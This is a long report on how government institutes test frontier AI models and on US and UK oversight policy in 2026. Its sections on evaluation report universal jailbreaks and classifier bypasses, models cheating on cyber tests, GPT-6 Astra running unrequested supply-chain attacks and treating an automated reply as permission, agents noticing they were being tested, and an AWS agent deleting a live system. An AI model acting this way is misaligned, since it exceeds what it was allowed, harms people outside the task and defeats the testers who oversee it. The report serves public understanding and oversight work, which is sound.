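UK AISI began its testing by questioning chatbots and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". By spring 2026 it had 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each task tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, so UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from end to end. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that challenges adapted from public competitions were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive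 monitoring poorly.

An institute's mandate also affects which harms it tests for, and it is unlikely to find harms it does not look for. After UK AISI changed its name, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that bias and discrimination no longer seemed to be a priority. UK AISI has since published work on political persuasion and on chatbots that flatter their users, so it has not confined itself to weapons and hacking.

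Testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They give the model tools, a scaffold (software that lets it work through a task in many steps) and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. The budget can greatly affect the result. In April 2026, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and the best model's performance was still improving at that limit.

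UK AISI caps the token budget at 2.5 million on its shorter tasks so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that results under this cap understate what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate how long a task has to be before they start to fail.

The testers run each task several times, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time, and they examine the records. A success doesn't show that a model has the skill being tested if it found the answer somewhere instead of solving the problem. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

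UK AISI reports weaknesses to the developer, often while the tests are still running. From May to August 2025, its staff met with OpenAI's staff about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers during critical phases.

The public sees only part of the results. In December 2024, the British and American institutes published an overview and a detailed technical report on OpenAI's o1 model (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). After the 2025 safeguard tests, UK AISI published a short note that referred readers to the companies' websites. An institute has good reason not to publish a working attack, but the public relied mostly on the tested companies to learn what the government's testers had found.

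### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Institutes test a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards in different ways. If the concern is that a model could break into a company's network, its capability is whether it can do so, its behaviour is whether it would do so when nobody has asked, and its safeguards determine whether it would refuse a criminal who did ask.

| Kind of test | Question | Usual set-up | What a single result can show |
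|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do at its best? | Refusals and filters off, large budget | One success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions |
| Behaviour | What does the model do when it has a choice? | A realistic task with an opportunity to misbehave | One bad act shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is |
| Safeguards | Can an attacker get past the protections? | Protections on, skilled testers attacking | One working attack shows a gap |

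A capability test with the safeguards off does not measure what a criminal could get from the public product, and a high score does not mean that a release will lead to disaster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, described sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 caused no cyber catastrophe when it launched, even though it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

By December 2025, UK AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The safeguards had still improved. The time its testers needed to find a universal (general-purpose) jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly 40-fold. That figure depends on the attackers' methods as well as on the safeguards.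 In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Ten attempts on a simulated network

UK AISI's best-known capability test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer saved version of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

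Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled from 30 to 60 per cent in a month. A standard way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95 per cent interval, which for 3 successes in 10 runs from 6.7 to 65.2 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 6.7 per cent would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding three or more times, and one with a rate of 65.2 per cent would have the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer. The result therefore fits both a model that usually fails and one that succeeds nearly two times in three. For 6 in 10, the interval is 26 to 88 per cent.

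The two intervals overlap from 26 to 65 per cent. If the two versions were equally able and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap of three or more successes would appear about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody could say with confidence from this count alone that the newer version was better.

UK AISI also had evidence from a second range, "Cooling Tower". The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete it, after the earlier version had failed to finish. Counting completed steps is also more informative than counting successes, because it distinguishes a failed attempt that reaches step 30 from one that stops at step 5. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

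A single run can noticeably change such results. UK AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, then 3 in 10 in its May report. The institute would need up to a hundred attempts to estimate a success rate to within about ten percentage points. A hundred attempts would cost about $17,000 in tokens at $168 each, the median for a newer model on a harder range. That is not prohibitive, but someone would also have to examine a hundred long records.

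| Model | Reported in 2026 | Range | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

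These intervals measure only the chance variation between repeated attempts on one network, not how a model would perform on a different one. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Even one complete attack would have been enough to support that more limited conclusion.

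UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that OpenAI's newest model solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

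The result still has limits, many of which UK AISI listed itself. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. UK AISI had also turned off some Windows defences for technical reasons, and a mistake in the range's configuration gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Test results can therefore overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

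Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reported that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

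### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation before the model's release, with its cyber classifiers off, and published the findings on 28 September 2026. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and they were outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

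UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Testers without access to that reasoning might have attributed the behaviour to a simple misunderstanding.

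OpenAI had judged the same model more favourably. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, it found that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both findings can be correct, because a model can behave better on average and worse in the situations that matter most. OpenAI measured behaviour across a large body of everyday work, while UK AISI used information from earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure. An outside tester adds most when it looks for something the developer's own tests did not cover, as UK AISI did in this case.

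The 29.2 per cent comes from tests with the classifiers off, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so the figure does not estimate how often the public version attacks anyone. UK AISI also acknowledged that tests based on past incidents do not reveal new kinds of failure, which it called an urgent and open problem. The finding became public 25 days after the release began.

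### What developers changed

The most detailed evidence that testing makes models safer comes from the two companies' accounts of September 2025. OpenAI described work by the US centre on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's team found two new flaws but first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. Testers with less time might have stopped there. On further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

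UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed the product in response to some, changed how it enforced its policies in response to others, and trained its classifiers further. It reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger as a result. By the end, testers needed sophisticated methods to find a universal attack, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

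Anthropic gave the two institutes several early versions of its classifiers. The testers found that they could get harmful content past the classifiers by falsely claiming that human review had taken place, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

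These accounts are credible evidence that the fixes happened, because they are specific, they admit faults in products that people were using or about to use, and both institutes endorsed them. But NIST and UK AISI both referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, and the companies chose which findings to describe. Their accounts do not show how many weaknesses remained or whether the companies rejected any advice, and neither company mentions delaying a release because of an institute's findings.

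### What a test cannot establish

A model that fails an attack in testing may still be capable of it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on attacking industrial control systems. UK AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching those systems. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range three times. Even ten failures in a row are statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to 31 per cent. A larger budget, better tools or a human guiding the model could also turn a failure into a success, and UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

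Some engineers object to treating a lack of bad test results as evidence of safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in safety cases for frontier AI, developers too often call a system safe because they cannot find problems with it at deployment. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, can point to design decisions throughout an aircraft's development that reduced the danger, not just to the fact that it did not crash in tests.

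The comparison is fair but hard to act on, because aerospace engineers understand how a wing carries a load, whereas AI developers often cannot say which training decision produced a given behaviour. Until they can, oversight will have to rely on tests more than Feakins and colleagues would like.

The version an institute tests may also differ from the one people use. Developers often keep training a model after giving an institute a copy, and UK AISI noted that later checkpoints can differ meaningfully in ability without any new release. A developer can also cite this difference in its defence. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. Stricter safeguards do matter for the risk to the public, but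 an attacker who got past them would still have access to the capability.

UK AISI said the main limitation of its findings on Astra was that the model may have known it was in a simulation. A model that suspects this may behave better, or it may attack more freely because nothing real is at stake. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, UK AISI said only that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. In a separate experiment in April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

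More realistic tests can reduce this problem, but they create other dangers. UK AISI reported that agents it had given live internet access acted against real people and organisations in July 2026.

A test before release misses much of what matters about a frontier model. OpenAI, for instance, was using Astra internally weeks before releasing it, and a pre-release test does not prevent harm from such use if the institute has not yet seen the model. A capability test can indicate how much damage a thief could do with the model's weights, but not how well the company guards them.

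The limits on what an institute can find out are not fixed. Anthropic gave the institutes access to models at various stages of development, and in July 2026 UK AISI described its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their models. Both kinds of work depended on the companies' cooperation.

Problems can also emerge after release, when a model is used with software and by people that testers did not anticipate. Bollinger and colleagues found a significant gap between laboratory evaluation and monitoring in real use. They cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

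### What UK AISI can demand and what it must negotiate

UK AISI has no legal power of its own to demand a model, a document or an explanation from a developer. Without a developer's consent, it can still study open-weight models and publicly available products. It can also influence what the government and citizens do by publishing its findings and briefing ministers. The day before the Zero Energy results were released, the Prime Minister, who had already received them, said publicly that it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. The National Cyber Security Centre used the same results to tell organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

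The institute must negotiate for everything else, including early access, helpful-only versions, disabled classifiers, internal documents and a view of the model's reasoning. More money buys more and better tests, but the institute must still negotiate for this access. The government's announced funding totals do not show how much the institute can spend in a year. Its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024. It has since published work on cyber-attacks, biology, persuasion, fraud and the control of AI agents, which suggests a considerably larger staff today. It also draws on outside help. The American security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

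Events in September 2026 showed that the institute depends on developers' consent to test their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision had caused concern inside the government and the institute. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

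Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but this does not fully explain the refusal, because UK AISI had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5, under a similar limit. Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident, which may have contributed.

Anthropic sells a generally available model, Claude Fable 5.1, that is built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. UK AISI could test Fable's protections as an outsider, but it would need Anthropic's agreement to measure what the model can do without them.

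## How has the United States divided the work between companies, its institute and its security agencies?

Like their British counterparts, American government testers need the developers' consent, but they work in several parts of the government. The US centre at NIST makes agreements with companies and leads unclassified tests. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, has been responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. The White House has also moved closer to the centre's daily work. The companies still set their own thresholds and decide when to release a model.

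### Testing by agreement

The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 took place later that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier companies.

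At the time, the federal approach included mandatory reporting as well as voluntary access. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, which left the voluntary agreements as the government's main way of learning about unreleased models.

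The agreements outlasted the change of name in June 2025, but the centre's mission changed around them. It became the main point of contact in government for companies that want their models tested. According to NIST, it also assesses foreign models, looks for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and follows the state of international competition. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre:

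- the adoption of AI throughout the American economy
- an international environment that favours American AI
- competition with China
- the secure deployment of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

Only secure deployment directly concerns what an American model might do to the public. The centre still tests for dangerous capabilities, but it must also promote the industry it tests.

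On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match directives from the Commerce Secretary. Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that the work would include its safeguards as well as its models. The centre had reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but the public has seen reports on only a few of them.

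An interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) carries out the evaluations under the centre's supervision, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. The article calls the group new, but the US AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024 with members from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies. TRAINS gives a small office access to specialists it could not afford to employ, such as nuclear and biological experts at the national laboratories. Through TRAINS, security agencies also took part in testing well before the 2026 order, though the civilian centre led the group.

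The administration did not disclose the terms of the May agreements, so outsiders do not know how early the centre receives a model, whether it gets a version that does not refuse requests, or whether a company has to respond to the centre's findings. The administration also did not say what it would do if a test went badly.

The centre has one link to a decision the government controls, which is what AI it buys for its own use. Under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, the centre supports the evaluation of models for USAi, a service through which government employees use AI (NIST). As a customer, the government can decline to buy a model that tests badly, but the company can still sell it to everyone else.

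### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the White House was considering an order that would have required developers to get approval before deploying a model. The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not include that requirement. It deals mainly with cybersecurity, and its third section covers frontier models.

Under that section, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to set up a system for assessing models. They had to develop a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in cyber operations, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order itself contains no score, amount of computing power or other definition. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after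 consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
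3. work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. If a company planned to give a covered model to selected banks and hospitals on 31 October, the government could have it from 1 October at the earliest. A public release might follow weeks later, and defenders could use the interval to find and repair flaws in their own systems. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before the partners received it would also be within the terms of the order. The order does not oblige a developer to wait for the results or act on them.

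The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that gave novices serious help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although the US centre could still test it under its own agreements. The 30-day period of access also depends on a planned release. A company can ask about a model at any stage of development, but the period never begins if the company uses the model only internally.

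Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The exclusion does not cover the rest of the order. Another provision preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Congress can still create a licence by statute. The order could therefore coexist with the export restrictions that the government placed on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the same month.

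The president could set up a voluntary system without waiting for Congress, and it gives companies some reasons to take part, including help from agencies that know how foreign states attack. But the Congressional Research Service warned that the system could miss risks if a major developer declined, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. Companies that took part might face more probing questions about their training data and the design of their models. The government would also store sensitive details about many companies' models, making its systems a more attractive target for spies.

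### What went to the NSA and what stayed with NIST

NIST has only a small part in the order's new system. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the framework. The order does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST about the designation. The centre keeps its existing work.

| Task | Who leads | NIST's part |
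|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Designation of covered frontier models | Director of the NSA | None named |
| Voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | None named |
| Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | US centre | Leads |
| Testing agreements with developers | US centre | Leads |
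| Assessment of foreign models | US centre | Leads |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | NIST and the US centre | Leads |

There is a good case for giving the cyber threshold to the NSA. Its staff know which defences hold against a skilled state attacker, and much of that knowledge is classified. A secret benchmark is also harder for developers to train on, deliberately or by accident, as OpenAI feared it had done with one of its Astra tests.

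But keeping a benchmark secret prevents researchers outside government from pointing out its flaws, and flaws are common even in public benchmarks. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its model scored, but the public has no right to see the results.

The NSA also has its own uses for a model that finds unknown software flaws, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The same agencies are now judging how dangerous these models are and seeking to use them. Daily use may improve the agencies' tests by teaching staff what the models can do, but it may also make the agencies reluctant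 to tell a developer to weaken a capability they want.

The framework was due by 1 August. The administration finalised it that month but did not disclose it. The threshold is classified and the framework's terms are unknown, so outsiders cannot work out for themselves whether a model such as GPT-6 Astra is covered or what its developer agreed to. The US centre plays some role in the framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report from October. The centre could be running tests, advising the NSA or just keeping in touch with the companies.

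Work has moved from NIST to security agencies whose funding and leadership are unsettled. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the new clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the head of information security at the software company Palantir, on 9 November, as CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA* reported.

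### The halt to published evaluations

The centre stopped publishing reports on individual models around the time of the order. In late November, the newest evaluation on its page covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

The US centre's own series of reports seems to have ended in June, but one joint result appeared later. UK AISI published a preliminary assessment, made with the centre, of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. It found that Kimi K3 trailed leading American models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

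Even before the halt, the centre published little about American models. The evaluations that NIST listed after the centre was renamed in June 2025 covered Chinese systems, including several from DeepSeek. The centre could test these open-weight models without the developers' permission, and the work matched its instructions to follow competition with China. The public learned about the centre's 2025 tests of American models mostly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts. The halt therefore removed an independent source of information about foreign models but changed little about what the public knew of the centre's findings on American ones.

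The centre continued to issue guidance. In October, it published a set of practices for handling AI incidents under its newest name. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, which is too broad if "research" includes such guidance. But guidance on how developers and testers should work cannot replace the missing evaluation reports, which would show the public, other governments and potential customers what a particular model can do.

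The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. The halt may have resulted from the order, which moved the assessment of cyber capabilities into a classified process, or from disruption inside the centre, which lost its director in July. The halt does not prove that the centre has stopped testing, because most of its evaluations were never public.

### Three heads in four months

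The centre had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns lasted less than a week. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, reports at the time suggested that the administration forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not disclose his reasons. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head.

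The centre still had no permanent head on 8 November, according to the Associated Press, and there was no sign of an appointment by early December. An acting head can keep tests going, but the centre has to negotiate for almost everything it gets from the companies. An acting head who also runs a large standards agency has less time to negotiate and less reason to make plans that a successor might drop.

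The centre's budget is still $10 million a year, although the centre now deals with at least five companies, up from two at the start, and their models take longer to test. The Associated Press put the budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the British institute. The comparison somewhat understates American capacity because the centre can draw on staff from other agencies through TRAINS, but those agencies have their own priorities and the centre cannot order them to help. OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, urged policymakers during the summer to give the centre more money and support.

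In July, the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV noted that the centre did not. The June order had asked for a similar clearinghouse and gave NIST no part in it either.

A Commerce Secretary created the centre, and another could abolish it or reshape it, as one did in June 2025. Congress could make it more secure by writing it into law. On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and authorise funding for the centre (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate spending bill. By early December there was no sign that Congress had passed Obernolte's bill.

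### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed the "Super Intelligence" order, which probably led to the centre's latest change of name, and leading AI companies signed the White House accord the same day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

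The change of vocabulary seems to have had little legal effect. In October, the Marine Corps issued guidance telling its staff that "Super Intelligence" covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stay the same. The Pentagon's AI office, which changed its name on 13 November, also said its programmes would continue without interruption, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

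The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, may matter more, because it changes who coordinates the agencies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times named three other leaders of the force: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

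Trump assigned the force to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and its dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The announced tasks do not include testing models or setting thresholds. The people named in these reports include some from the Treasury and the Pentagon, which both have duties under the June order, but none from NIST or the Commerce Department. Ferguson's position is unusual because his commission is investigating several of the companies whose lead the force is meant to protect.

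### A line to the White House

The first report of a change in the centre's own chain of command came a week later. CNA's Reuters report of 12 October relayed an account by the news site The Information, which cited a White House official as saying that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been in April, the month in which Burns arrived and left.

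The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account differs from the previous one on whether anyone was to move and how formal the change was, but the two draw on different sources and agree on its direction. Neither mentions a published order, and the centre remains legally part of the Commerce Department.

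The White House official who spoke to The Information attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That is plausible, since by autumn a company with a powerful new model might have had to deal with the centre, the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and the White House. Some observers told the Associated Press that placing the centre closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that politicians could alter or mute its findings. An informal arrangement makes that fear harder to confirm or rule out, because it leaves few records of who asked for a change.

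### November and early December 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described several frontier AI bills that members were revising or preparing, and a new cross-party AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. One bill, introduced on 10 November, would make review before release mandatory and give the job to the NSA instead of the US centre, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It would put into law a much stronger form of the division of work that the June order began. In late November, frontier AI bills were still in committee.

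The administration meanwhile continued with the accord on 3 December, when members of its AI task force met representatives of SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report, identifies the task force as the Super Intelligence Force. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

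These companies only partly overlap with those whose models the US centre tests. Microsoft has a testing agreement but was not at the meeting. Meta, which trains frontier models, attended but is not among the five companies covered by the agreements of 2024 and May 2026. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. The administration now has dates to monitor, but the accord itself sets no penalty for a company that misses one.

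## Can a government stop a release when review is voluntary?

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for voluntary review of frontier models, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market. It used export-control law, which the order had left unchanged. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier.

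### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
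|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The administration had first tried to stop the release by persuasion and failed, according to 9to5Mac, citing Axios. After the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others to say Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) relayed this from the Wall Street Journal, along with an account by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Sacks said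 the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

### An export order against a chatbot

Commerce Secretary Lutnick issued the order in a letter to Amodei. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

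Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Exporters can usually check published regulations to see whether a product needs a licence, but in this kind of letter the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely authority. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

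Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Members of Congress understood that he had relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, according to a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). That section lets the Commerce Department require a licence where it sees a risk of military-intelligence use.

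American export law also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

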